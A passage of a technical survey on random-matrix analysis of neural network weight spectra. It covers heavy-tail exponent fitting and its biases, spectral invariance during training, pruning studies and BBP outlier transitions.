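For a suspected heavy tail, the analyst picks a cut-off λ_min and assumes that the k eigenvalues at or above it have a density proportional to λ^(−α). A straight line drawn through the histogram on logarithmic axes would give an estimate of α, but Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, show that this method is biased. The standard alternative is maximum likelihood, which selects the exponent that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. The normalised density is

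f(λ) = ((α − 1)/λ_min) · (λ/λ_min)^(−α).

Taking the logarithm of the product of these densities and setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

For the four tail eigenvalues 2, 3, 4 and 8, with λ_min = 2, the logarithms of the ratios λ/λ_min are 0, 0.405, 0.693 and 1.386. They sum to 2.485, so α = 1 + 4/2.485, or about 2.6. The Hill estimator, which Hu and colleagues use, has almost the same formula but does not count the eigenvalue that serves as the cut-off. With k = 3, it gives 2.2 for the same eigenvalues. The difference vanishes for large k but can matter for a layer with few eigenvalues, because its tail is short. The standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√k, which is 0.8 for the four eigenvalues here and would still be 0.16 for a hundred with the same α.

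The formula returns an exponent for any set of numbers above the cut-off. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019) points out that the estimate depends only on the geometric mean of the data. Four identical eigenvalues of 3.72 have the same geometric mean as 2, 3, 4 and 8, so they give the same α of 2.6, although they look nothing like a power law. Nearly a fifth of the eigenvalues of the 500 by 2,000 noise matrix exceed 1.5, and the formula gives them an α close to 7.

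An exponent therefore needs a separate check of the fit. Martin and Mahoney use the method from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), which relies on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest difference between the share of the data above a value and the share that the fitted law predicts. The distance is 0.25 for 2, 3, 4 and 8, and 0.63 for the four identical eigenvalues. The procedure fits α at every possible cut-off and keeps the cut-off with the smallest distance. It then simulates many samples from the fitted law to estimate how often chance produces a distance as large as the observed one, and uses likelihood ratios to compare the power law with other distributions.

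This method can reject a power law even for data simulated from one, as Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) note in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) repeats the criticism. Martin and Mahoney tested the estimator on random matrices whose entries have power-law tails, where theory predicts the exponent of the spectrum. The estimates matched the theory well for very heavy tails, drifted from it for moderate ones because the matrices were finite, and became unreliable for light ones. They trust the estimator for α between about 1.5 and 3.5. The two InceptionV3 layers have fitted exponents of 5.26 and 4.48, outside that range, so these values are weak evidence of how heavy the tails are.

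Even a good fit does not establish a power law, because other distributions look almost the same over the available range. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, name two: the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the eigenvalue is Gaussian, and the truncated power law, whose density is proportional to λ^(−α)·e^(−βλ) with a small β. On logarithmic axes, a pure power law has a constant slope of −α, while a truncated one has a slope of −α − βλ. With β = 0.01, the truncated slope steepens by 0.27 between λ = 3 and λ = 30. A log-normal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 3 steepens by 0.26 over the same range. Few weight spectra have tails that span much more than a factor of ten, and with a hundred tail eigenvalues, the uncertainty in α is more than half as large as these changes in slope.

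In the pretrained image classifiers that Martin and Mahoney examined, either a pure or a truncated power law fitted better than an exponential, a stretched exponential or a log-normal. The truncated form fitted best in all ten layers with an exponent α below 2.19, and the pure form fitted best in the rest. The heaviest tails therefore fall off sooner than a pure power law predicts. Hodgkinson and colleagues also note that truncated fits can be more informative for weight matrices. The choice between the two forms matters little for the classification, since both count as heavy-tailed, but it does affect theories that derive a particular exponent.

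### Aspect-ratio bias

Exponents are also hard to compare between layers because the width of the noise bulk depends on the shape of the matrix. For a large square matrix of pure noise, fitting a power law to the larger half of the eigenvalues gives an α of about 2.1. The same fit gives about 3.8 for a pure-noise matrix with the proportions 512 by 100. The square matrix therefore appears to have a much heavier tail, with an exponent typical of well-trained layers, even though both matrices are noise.

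Hu and colleagues demonstrated this bias in untrained networks. The usual fit gave some layers of freshly initialised ResNet-34 and VGG-19 image classifiers much larger exponents than others, although all the layers were equally untrained. When they widened the networks, the exponent of the final layer rose as its matrix became more elongated. The bias persists after training. In networks trained to sort photographs into 100 classes, final layers with 512 by 100 matrices had exponents that would normally indicate poor training.

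Hu and colleagues' remedy, FARMS (fixed-aspect-ratio matrix subsampling), slides a window of fixed proportions over each matrix, computes the eigenvalues of every submatrix, pools them and fits the exponent to the pool. With this method, the untrained layers had nearly identical exponents, and widening the network no longer changed the result. They also used the exponents to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of the language model LLaMA-7B when removing 80% overall. The pruned model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 96.0 with exponents from whole matrices and 79.4 with 2,000 by 2,000 windows. With 500 by 500 windows, however, it ranged from 88 to 99, depending on the number of windows.

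FARMS makes exponents comparable across layers, but they still don't test for learning, because Hu and colleagues got their best results with square windows, and square noise matrices already have low exponents. Windowing also shrinks outliers more than it shrinks the edge of the noise. If a learned direction is spread evenly over a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a 2,000 by 2,000 window reduces its eigenvalue to about 0.24 times its original value, but reduces the noise edge only to 0.49 times. A modest outlier can therefore disappear into the bulk, so the edge test should use the whole matrix.

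The bias does not affect comparisons of the same matrix at different points in training, because the matrix's dimensions don't change. Wang and colleagues tracked α in the weight matrix of the student trained with Adam and found that it fell as the heavy tail emerged, mostly early in training.

### Comparing a spectrum with its own start

Wang and colleagues also use a quantile–quantile plot to compare whole spectra before and after training. They sort the eigenvalues of the initial and trained matrices, pair them by rank, and plot each pair as a point, with the initial eigenvalue on one axis and the trained one on the other. If the spectrum has not changed, all the points lie on the diagonal. A single outlier moves only the last point off the diagonal, while a heavy tail bends the whole upper end away from it.

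The plot needs no formula for the noise spectrum, no bins and no estimated edge, so it also works for kernel matrices. It separates changes of scale from changes of shape. If every weight were halved, the points would lie on a straight line through the origin with a slope of 1/4. The method requires a copy of the initial matrix, which publishers of pretrained models rarely provide. For an ordinary weight matrix, an analyst can draw a substitute from the same initial distribution, because eigenvalue repulsion makes the bulks of two large noise matrices nearly identical.

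Wang and colleagues judge these plots by eye and set no threshold for how far the points can deviate from the diagonal before a bulk no longer counts as invariant. The plots also don't show changes that leave the eigenvalues the same. If training only rotated the weight matrix, every point would stay on the diagonal, even though each hidden unit would respond to a different direction in the input.

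## Why the random bulk can survive training

A spectrum can stay almost the same during training because fitting the labels requires only a small change to the weights. The student network from the first section has 2,000 training examples and a 1,500 by 1,000 first-layer matrix W, and we assume here that only W trains. The 1.5 million entries of W have a typical size of 1, so its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is about 1,225. The output at any input sums contributions from all 1,500 hidden units, so many tiny coordinated changes have a large combined effect. An update with a Frobenius norm of about 1 is enough to change the output at one input by 1. The updates for different examples are nearly perpendicular, so fitting all 2,000 labels takes an update with a norm of roughly √2000, or 45, which is about 4% of the norm of W. The exact figure depends on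 how much the gradients of different examples overlap.

### The perturbation argument

An inequality due to Hoffman and Wielandt turns this small movement into a statement about the spectrum. Let A be the matrix W/√d before training and B the same matrix afterwards, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be their singular values in decreasing order. Expanding the square gives

‖A − B‖² = Σ aᵢ² + Σ bᵢ² − 2 tr(AᵀB),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is at most Σ aᵢbᵢ, a value it reaches when A and B have the same singular vectors. Therefore

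Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² ≤ ‖A − B‖².

Dividing by p, the number of singular values, shows that the mean squared shift is at most ‖A − B‖²/p.

In the example, dividing W by √d reduces the norm of the update from 45 to 1.41, so its squared norm is 2. With p = 1,000, the mean squared shift is at most 0.002, so a typical singular value moves by no more than about 0.045. This is about 2% of the width of the noise bulk, which runs from 0.22 to 2.22. If the number of examples, the input dimension and the width all grow a hundredfold, the squared norm of the scaled update is still about 2, but it is spread over 100,000 singular values, so the typical shift drops below 0.005. The shift in the bulk of the eigenvalue spectrum also shrinks as these sizes grow.

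However, the inequality limits only the sum of the squared changes in the singular values, so the whole change can fall on one of them. An update of norm 1.41 along the leading singular vectors would move the largest singular value from 2.22 to 3.64, and the largest eigenvalue from 4.95 to about 13. At most 50 singular values can move by more than 0.2, since 50 × 0.2² = 2, whatever the size of the matrix. Fifty eigenvalues out of 100,000 are too few to see in a histogram of the bulk, but they may contain everything the network has learned.

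A large update can also leave the bulk nearly unchanged if its rank is low. When an update has rank k, the (i + k)-th singular value of the trained matrix cannot exceed the i-th singular value of the original, and the same holds with the two matrices exchanged. The share of singular values above any level therefore changes by at most k/p, where p is the number of singular values, however large the update is. For a layer with 512 singular values and an update of rank 10, the limit is about 2%. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value of the scaled update stayed roughly constant as the networks grew. If the update were spread evenly over all directions, its largest singular value would shrink, so they suggest that the update is close to low rank.

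### The invariance theorem

To prove that the bulk survives, one has to show that the total update stays bounded until the network has fit its data. Wang and colleagues show this for the two-layer student in the proportional limit. They assume that only the first layer is trained, by full-batch gradient descent, and that the second-layer weights are independent, with mean zero and absolute value at most 1. They also assume Gaussian inputs, a smooth and centred activation function, and a teacher whose output cannot change abruptly between nearby inputs.

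Their Lemma 5.1 covers a fixed number of training steps at a learning rate that does not grow with the network. Over these steps, the scaled weights, the CK and the NTK each change by at most order 1/n, so every eigenvalue stays in place, including the largest. But the network's output changes by at most order 1/√n, so the network has learned almost nothing yet.

Theorem 5.2 follows training to the end. It needs two more conditions: the ratio of width to input dimension must exceed some threshold, and the learning rate η must stay below a constant times n. The bound on η can grow with n because the loss is an average over n examples. The proof works with the matrix J of gradients, which has one row per training example and satisfies NTK = JJᵀ:

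1. Before training, the smallest singular value of J is at least 2α, where α is a positive constant that depends on the activation function.
2. The norm of the initial errors is of order √n.
3. J changes slowly. If W moves a distance D, J changes by at most a constant times D/√h. Within a distance of order √n from the start, J therefore changes by at most a constant times √(n/h).
4. If the network is wide enough, that change is smaller than α, so the smallest singular value of J stays above α throughout this region.
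5. Every step then multiplies the bound on the error by 1 − ηα²/(2n). The errors shrink so fast that the whole path of the weights has a length of order √n, and W never leaves the region.

Corollary 5.3 combines this path length with the perturbation argument. The scaled weights, the CK and the NTK each change by at most a constant in Frobenius norm, so in the limit all three keep their initial spectra. Wang and colleagues use a textbook bound on the distance between two spectra instead of the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, but both depend on the Frobenius norm.

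The corollary concerns the bulk and does not exclude outliers. It also does not prove that training is lazy, since a bounded change in the NTK can still matter if it lies in a few important directions. Its conditions do not cover most practical training. When Wang and colleagues trained both layers, with up to 11,000 examples, they found that the changes in W and the CK still looked bounded but could not confirm this for the NTK, probably because the second layer moved by an amount comparable to its own size. The width condition, however, seems stricter than necessary, because the bounds held in simulations with only 0.6 hidden units per example.

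A network can learn a good deal while its spectra keep their initial shapes. In one run, Wang and colleagues trained only the first layer of a student network with 3,000 hidden units on 2,000 examples until the training loss was below 0.00001. All three spectra matched their starting shapes, yet the network explained 56% of the variance of the labels on new data.

### Fine-tuned language models

The inequality makes no assumption about the starting matrix, so it also applies when training starts from a pretrained model, whose spectrum is not pure noise. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compares the query, key and value matrices in language models' attention layers before and after fine-tuning. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning shifted the singular values by at most 0.005, but the singular vectors rotated, and those with small singular values rotated most.

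The rotation is weaker evidence of relearning than it seems, because singular vectors inside a dense bulk can rotate a long way under an update that hardly changes the matrix. In the 1,500 by 1,000 example, neighbouring singular values are about 0.002 apart. An evenly spread update of norm 1.41 has entries of about 0.001, enough to mix neighbouring singular vectors noticeably.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning hardly changes the spectrum when rewards are based on automatically checkable answers, but it reports that supervised fine-tuning distorts the spectrum. The disagreement over fine-tuning may come from the size of the updates, because the inequality guarantees a nearly unchanged spectrum only when the update is small. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that most of the gain in reasoning comes from the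 update's leading singular direction, even though that direction contains only a minority of the update's squared norm. The remaining singular values decline steadily, in a pattern that the paper attributes to training and not to random noise.

### Level spacings and vector entries in fully trained networks

Thamm and colleagues looked for noise that survives training in networks trained without any of the theorem's restrictions. Their main example is a network with three hidden layers of 512 units that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 100% training accuracy and 54.7% test accuracy. After training, most singular values of its second hidden layer still follow an MP-like curve, and some larger ones lie beyond it. The strict MP law no longer fits, so they let the edges and the scale vary separately when fitting the curve.

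Their main test uses the gaps between neighbouring singular values, which do not depend on the overall shape of the spectrum. They first stretch the spectrum so that the average gap is 1 everywhere. In a random matrix, eigenvalue repulsion makes the gap s closely follow the Wigner surmise,

P(s) = (πs/2) · exp(−πs²/4).

Under this law, 0.8% of gaps are smaller than 0.1, compared with 9.5% for points placed independently. Thamm and colleagues also fit the Brody distribution, whose parameter β is 1 for the Wigner surmise and 0 for independent points.

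| Network | Matrices | p-values against the Wigner surmise | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 512 units, three runs | 9 | 0.35 to 0.99 | 0.79 to 1.04 |
| Layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 units | 3 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.91 to 1.03 |
| Reduced AlexNet, one convolutional layer | 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| AlexNet | 3 | 0.16 to 0.67 | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| VGG16 | 3 | 0.31 to 0.92 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 3 | 0.38 to 0.65 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

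The test does not reject the Wigner surmise for any of these 22 matrices at the 5% level. Eighteen of the fitted values of β are slightly below 1, which could mean that repulsion weakens a little during training, but most of these differences are within the margin of error. A second test, sensitive to longer distances, measures how much the number of singular values varies between windows that should hold the same number on average. When that average is 10, random matrix theory predicts a variance of about 0.9, compared with 10 for independent points. The trained networks stay close to the random matrix prediction.

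Wigner spacings between eigenvalues show that a matrix retains some randomness, but not that training left the bulk unchanged. Random matrices with very different spectra share the same spacing law, and adding a small amount of noise to a structured matrix can be enough to produce it.

The singular vectors give more specific evidence. In a random matrix, the entries of a singular vector of length m follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/√m, which physicists call the Porter–Thomas distribution. Thamm and colleagues tested every singular vector against this distribution. Most were consistent with it, and the clear exceptions were vectors with the largest singular values. In the reduced AlexNet, vectors at both ends of the spectrum deviated, but this result is less reliable because the matrix has only 300 non-zero singular values.

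This test can also miss structure, because it detects only structure that shows up in individual entries. If the teacher's direction β in a student–teacher experiment is random, a singular vector that matches β perfectly has Gaussian entries, so the test cannot distinguish it from noise.

### What weight decay does to the bulk

If the noise has no effect on the outputs, changing it does not lower the training loss, so gradient descent on that loss alone can leave it in place. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of the weights, which gradient descent can lower by shrinking the noise. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with weight decay, the noise vanishes as training converges to a minimum.

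In the proof, the trained matrix is the sum of a signal S and Gaussian noise R, which has a negligible effect on the outputs. Shrinking R by a small fraction ε lowers the weight decay penalty by about 2εμ‖R‖², where μ is the strength of the weight decay. The prediction loss changes by at most ε times a quantity that tends to zero as the network grows. At a minimum of the total loss, no small change can lower that loss, so ‖R‖² must also tend to zero. The bulk therefore shrinks toward zero, while the outliers remain.

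The theorem assumes its key premise, that R hardly affects the outputs, and real training usually stops long before it converges. In practice, training may therefore only shrink the bulk rather than remove it. If all the noise shrinks at the same rate, the bulk stays light-tailed but is no longer invariant, as in the earlier example of halved weights.

### Removing the noise

If the bulk contains nothing useful, deleting it should do no harm. Pruning, which sets weights to zero to make a network smaller, tests this. The 2025 method fits an MP curve to every layer of a vision transformer and initially removes more weights from the layers that look most random. For the two layers from the start of the first section, its first-round targets are about 5.9% of the weights in the noise-like layer and 0.5% in the other. The difference between the targets has almost disappeared by the last of the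 19 rounds.

Removing 30% of the weights of a base-size model lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and one pass of fine-tuning reduced the drop to 0.6 points. A larger model lost 0.8 points at 30% and recovered them fully. With 50% of its weights removed, it was still 1.4 points below its original accuracy after twelve passes of fine-tuning.

In 2026, Berlyand and colleagues compared several pruning methods on a vision transformer with an original accuracy of 85.11%. One method deletes the smallest weights, and another uses the MP edge to decide what to remove. A hybrid method removes too many weights, then restores the most useful ones, and uses the MP fit only to set a budget for each layer. With half of the weights removed, these methods scored 81.67%, 82.57% and 83.37%, respectively. With 70% removed, they scored 67.44%, 71.53% and 78.01%. With 20% removed, their scores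 were within about 0.1 points of one another.

The MP fit therefore helps to locate expendable weights, especially when a method removes many of them, but this does not show that the directions inside the bulk contain nothing useful. All the 2026 scores were measured after fine-tuning, which can repair damage, and the best method relies heavily on restoring weights. In the most direct test, from the 2025 work, setting small singular values to zero "significantly degraded the network's performance", so Berlyand and colleagues left that step out.

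### Information in small singular values

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, studied such damage in language models. They sorted the singular values of each matrix in the model Pythia into ten groups by size, deleted one group at a time from all matrices of one type, and measured the increase in perplexity. Deleting the largest tenth increased perplexity the most. In the up- and down-projections, which widen and narrow the representation inside each block, deleting the smallest tenth increased it more than deleting the groups in the middle.

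Many of these small singular values lie below the lower edge of the MP bulk, so a test that uses both edges would flag them. They can carry information because a noise matrix four times as long as it is wide has singular values between 0.5σ and 1.5σ. If training pushes one down to 0.1σ, the layer suppresses that direction far more than noise would. In a square matrix, singular values can't fall below the noise bulk, because it already extends to zero.

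The singular vectors support this reading. In an up-projection of the language model BERT, vectors at both ends of the spectrum overlap by more than 0.5 with the main directions of the layer's inputs, while the best match expected by chance is about 0.12. The overlap is considerably lower inside the bulk. These results contradict the rule that everything below the upper edge is noise, but they are compatible with noise between the two edges.

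Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning did not measurably change the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. But a model that loses them first can compensate during fine-tuning, and the Pythia results show harm even without fine-tuning. The difference in accuracy may therefore depend more on the order of the two steps than on where the information is stored.

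Their experiments on small image classifiers show that pruning singular values inside the bulk can harm a network. A network trained in the lazy regime reached 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 53% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Deleting the smallest 20% of the singular values clearly hurt the lazy network but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one.

In a further test, they froze the first two layers of a network at their random initial values and trained only the rest, which gave 46% accuracy. When they then deleted singular values amounting to 80% of the total in those two layers, accuracy fell to chance. A fully trained network still reached 50% after the same deletion. The later layers of the partly frozen network had learned to rely on the exact random values in the first two.

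## How learned directions appear as outliers

The perturbation inequality allows a small update to push one singular value far beyond the bulk, but it does not show when this happens. That depends on how strong the learned structure is relative to the noise. The simplest model of a trained weight matrix has a single learned direction:

W = X + θ a bᵀ.

X is a p by q noise matrix, with p no larger than q and entries of variance 1/q, so its scale σ² is 1. The vectors a and b have length one and are unrelated to the noise. The added term maps each input to a multiple of a, in proportion to the input's component along b. Its only non-zero singular value is θ, the strength of the signal.

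### The BBP transition

As θ grows from zero, the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ stays at the edge of the bulk until θ passes a threshold, then separates from it. This is the *BBP transition*, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who proved it for sample covariance matrices. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) covers rectangular matrices with many kinds of noise, including how their singular vectors behave.

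Their argument reduces the problem to one equation. For a number z above the largest noise singular value, let D(z) be the product of two averages of z/(z² − s²). One average runs over the p singular values s of X, and the other over the same values plus q − p zeros. Only averages matter, because a and b have no special relation to the noise. In a large matrix, z is a singular value of W if

D(z) = 1/θ².

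For MP noise, D equals 1/√c at the edge of the bulk and decreases as z moves away from it. The equation therefore has a solution only if 1/θ² is smaller than 1/√c, that is, if

θ > c^(1/4).

Solving for z and squaring gives the position of the outlier in the spectrum of WWᵀ:

λ = (1 + θ²)(c + θ²)/θ² = θ² + 1 + c + c/θ².

In the 500 by 2,000 example, c is 0.25 and the threshold is about 0.71. A signal of strength 1.5 produces an outlier at 3.25 × 2.5/2.25, or about 3.61, beyond the edge at 2.25. A signal of strength 0.6 leaves the largest eigenvalue at 2.25, and the histogram looks like that of pure noise.

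The outlier's singular vectors, â and b̂, only partly match the true ones. Their squared overlaps are

(â·a)² = 1 − c(1 + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + c)) and (b̂·b)² = 1 − (c + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + 1)).

Both are zero at the threshold and rise toward 1 as the signal gets stronger. For c = 0.25, the formulas give these values:

| Signal strength θ | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap with a | Squared overlap with b |
|---|---|---|---|
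| 0.6 | 2.25 (bulk edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 2.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 3.61 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 10.28 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A signal can stand out even when it is weaker than the largest noise singular value, which is 1.5 here. A signal of strength 1 would alone give an eigenvalue of 1, well inside the bulk, but signal and noise together give 2.5, which is above it. At the threshold, the signal's squared Frobenius norm is 0.5, compared with about 500 for the noise, so about 0.1% of the total is enough if it all lies in one direction.

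Detecting a direction is easier than estimating it accurately. Noise alone would hardly ever produce an eigenvalue of 2.30 in this matrix, yet the singular vectors of such an outlier are poor estimates of a and b. The estimate of a is the better of the two because a has fewer entries, so noise can deflect it in fewer dimensions.

For noise of scale σ, the threshold is σ·c^(1/4). The student network's scaled weight matrix has σ² = 1.5 and c = 2/3, so a learned direction produces an outlier only if its strength exceeds about 1.11.

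### Why a gradient step is close to rank one

A model with one learned direction would be of little use if training changed the weights in thousands of unrelated directions. For the two-layer network, however, the formula for the gradient shows why a few directions dominate. One step of gradient descent changes the weights of hidden unit i by a multiple of

vᵢ Σⱼ rⱼ φ′(wᵢ·xⱼ/√d) xⱼ,

where rⱼ is the error on example j. Only the slope φ′ depends on both the hidden unit and the example. If we replace it by its average value, every hidden unit moves along the same vector, Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ, by an amount proportional to its second-layer weight vᵢ. The whole update then has rank one. The variation of φ′ around its average adds a remainder, but this is spread over so many directions that it is weak in each of them.

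*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for the first step in the proportional limit, the ratio of the remainder's largest singular value to the gradient's shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes Gaussian inputs, a fixed second layer and an initial output close to zero, so the errors are nearly equal to the labels. The shared vector is then the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels. For a single-index teacher, this sum points toward β on average, but a finite number of examples adds sampling noise.

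The theorem gives the strength of the signal after a step with learning rate η:

θ = η μ √(m² + M·d/n).

Here μ is the average slope of the activation function, m is the size of the teacher's linear part, and M is the mean square of its output. An outlier appears if θ exceeds (h/d)^(1/4), and the bulk does not change. The squared overlap between the outlier's singular vector and β is the BBP overlap multiplied by

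m²/(m² + M·d/n),

which measures how closely the label-weighted sum follows β. For a linear teacher with m = M = 1 and two examples per input dimension, this factor is 2/3, so even a very strong outlier has a squared overlap of at most 0.67. A simulation with a tanh student and a ReLU teacher (ReLU sets negative values to zero) agreed with the theory: the bulk kept its MP shape, and one singular value separated from it near the predicted position.

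The formula also allows outliers unrelated to the teacher's direction. If the teacher is symmetric, such as the absolute value of x·β, its linear part m is zero. A large enough step still produces an outlier because M is positive, but the overlap with β is zero. The hidden units have all moved in the same direction, which is determined by sampling noise.

Even an aligned outlier can reflect a limited kind of learning. Ba and colleagues refitted the second layer on fresh data after the step. With a learning rate that stays constant as the network grows, the updated features predicted better than the initial ones but could not beat the best linear model of the inputs. With a rate that grows like √h, they can beat it for some teachers. The update's Frobenius norm is then comparable to that of the initial weights, whereas at the constant rate only its largest singular value is comparable to theirs.

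### Outliers and the number of classes

A network with several outputs has a separate error for each one, and each error adds a nearly rank-one term to the update. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) describe the training of a deep linear network as a sum of these terms. With C outputs, C outliers emerge from the bulk, and their growth closely matches the theory.

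In a classifier with K outputs, the predicted probabilities for an example add up to 1, as do the entries of its label, so the errors across the outputs add up to zero. A training step therefore supplies about K−1 strong directions. This fits the K−1 or K outliers that Meng and Yao count in trained weights. When there are K, the extra one comes from the overall mean of the data.

The BBP threshold also helps explain why K−1 of the outliers tend to move as a group. In one of Meng and Yao's artificial data sets, every pair of classes is equally far apart, so the K−1 differences between classes are equally strong. They should cross the threshold at about the same point and produce outliers at about the same position. In the eight-class networks, the group of seven stays outside the bulk once it emerges, while the single outlier repeatedly moves in and out of the bulk. Real classes differ in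 how distinct they are, so their outliers are more likely to emerge one by one.

### The learning-rate sweep

Wang and colleagues looked for the same transition after complete training. They trained both layers of one student network on one data set from their student–teacher setup, using SGD at a range of learning rates. Every run started from the same network and stopped when the training loss fell below 0.00001.

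One plot shows the largest eigenvalue of the scaled weight matrix at each learning rate, with a horizontal line at the upper edge of the matrix's initial bulk. A matching plot shows the CK, where learned weight directions can also produce outliers. Another plot shows alignment after training, measured by the absolute cosine between β and the leading right singular vector of W, and between the labels and the leading eigenvectors of the CK and the NTK.

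At low learning rates, the largest eigenvalues stay at the edge of the bulk and the alignments are weak. Above a threshold rate, outliers appear and the alignments become much stronger. The two main SGD runs used rates of 0.1, which is below the threshold, and 22, which is above it. All the runs fit the training data almost exactly, so incomplete training cannot explain the missing outliers. But the sweep covers only one network and one data set, and Wang and colleagues estimated the threshold from the plots without deriving a formula for it.

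The size of the update may explain why small steps leave no outlier. Fitting the 2,000 labels takes a scaled update with a norm of about 1.41, by the estimate in the previous section. If all of it lay along one direction unrelated to the noise, the outlier would be at 5.25, only slightly beyond the bulk edge at 4.95. If less than about 61% of its squared norm lay along that direction, the signal would be below the threshold of 1.11 and there would be no outlier.

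The one-step theorem explains less of this result than one might expect from their similarity. Ba and colleagues scale the network so that a single step can produce an outlier. In Wang and colleagues' network, one step at a learning rate of 22 adds a signal of only a few hundredths, so the outlier must build up over many steps. If the weights followed the same path at a smaller rate, they could build up the same signal in more steps. The path must therefore depend on the learning rate. Large, noisy steps may carry the weights farther before the loss settles, but the sweep does not test this.

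### When an outlier escapes

The learned directions depend on the initial noise, because each gradient is computed using the current weights, which contain that noise. The BBP model assumes that the learned direction and the noise are independent, so a theory of many training steps has to account for this dependence.

Lauditi and colleagues include this dependence. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, had already described the hidden weights of deep linear networks as noise plus low-rank signals. Lauditi and colleagues treat each step as adding a fixed number of rank-one terms. They track how similar the terms from different steps are and how strongly each term depends on the initial weights. These quantities determine a matrix whose determinant is zero exactly at the positions of the outliers. The *BBP time* is the first step at which such a position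 exists, when the outlier separates from the bulk. In this theory, the bulk keeps its initial MP shape.

The results cover two settings. One is a nonlinear network of any depth whose width goes to infinity while the input dimension, batch size and number of steps stay fixed. The other is a deep linear network in the proportional limit with a fixed number of outputs. Neither setting includes Wang and colleagues' learning-rate sweep, because their student network is nonlinear and they study it in the proportional limit.

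The theory accurately predicts how the outliers grow for a tanh network with three hidden layers and a single-index teacher with ten-dimensional inputs. Dividing the network's output by a larger constant, with the learning rate adjusted to match, produces stronger outliers, while a constant near zero leads to lazy training. In the linear networks, BBP times are much more consistent across widths under μP, which scales the output and learning rate and is meant to keep training comparable as networks grow. Under the student network's 1/√h scaling, the outliers' behaviour depends strongly on width.

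Lauditi and colleagues also trained ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with widths from 256 to 2,048 channels. Over thousands of training steps, a few outliers separated from a stable bulk in much the same way at each width. Solving the exact equations for such networks takes too much computation, so this experiment supports the general picture of a fixed bulk with moving outliers but does not test the equations' numerical predictions.

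### Escape as the noise shrinks

An outlier can also emerge because the bulk contracts. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, start with a linear student that learns a rank-one teacher matrix W* from unlimited data with uncorrelated inputs. Each gradient step moves every weight a fraction ε of the way toward the teacher's weight. After t steps, the student's matrix is

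x W₀ + (1 − x) W*, with x = (1 − ε)^t,

where W₀ is the initial matrix. The teacher has strength 1 and the initial noise has scale σ², so the current signal has strength 1 − x and the current noise is σx in place of σ. The BBP condition becomes 1 − x > σx·c^(1/4), which gives an escape time of

t = ln(1 + σ·c^(1/4)) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For c = 0.5 and σ = 1, the numerator is 0.61. With ε = 0.1, the escape time is 5.8, so the outlier appears at step 6. It appears at step 61 with ε = 0.01, and at step 1 with any ε between 0.46 and 1.

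Park and colleagues use this to draw a phase diagram of trainability, with the step size on one axis and 1/σ on the other. They recommend the region where an outlier appears after one step and the weights still approach the teacher steadily, which requires ε to be below 1. This region disappears when the initial weights are very large.

The linear model, however, can train successfully without an outlier after one step. For every step size between 0 and 1, the escape time is finite and the student converges to the teacher. Between 1 and 2, the student still converges, but the weights overshoot at every step. Training diverges only above 2, where the updates become numerically unstable. The BBP boundary therefore separates fast learning from slow learning.

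Simulations with 100 by 200 matrices matched the predicted outlier positions and alignments. For tanh and ReLU students, Park and colleagues calculated the boundaries only for the first step, but the boundaries still separated the different kinds of behaviour after 75 steps. In deep networks trained on real data, they found similar regions in the final test loss.

Real data have no known teacher, so researchers cannot compare the leading eigenvector with β. Park and colleagues instead compare the leading eigenvectors from runs with different random starting weights. These vectors are unrelated in pure noise, but a shared signal in the data makes them point in similar directions. The test needs only repeated training, so researchers can also apply it to networks whose task nobody fully understands.

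### Outliers that return to the bulk

If the noise grows during training, an outlier can disappear again. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) shows this in a linear model with a rank-one teacher, noisy labels, and inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. In the main example, the data matrix has a singular value of 1 in half of the directions and 0.1 in the other half. Learning speed depends on the square of these values, so the model learns a hundred times more slowly in the second half.

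The network first learns the teacher along the strong directions, and an outlier emerges. It then begins to fit the label noise along the weak directions. Inputs are small in those directions, so fitting the noise requires large weights, and the learned noise ends up ten times as large as in the strong directions. The bulk widens until it absorbs the outlier. The teacher's contribution to the weights never shrinks, so the network retains what it learned even after the outlier disappears.

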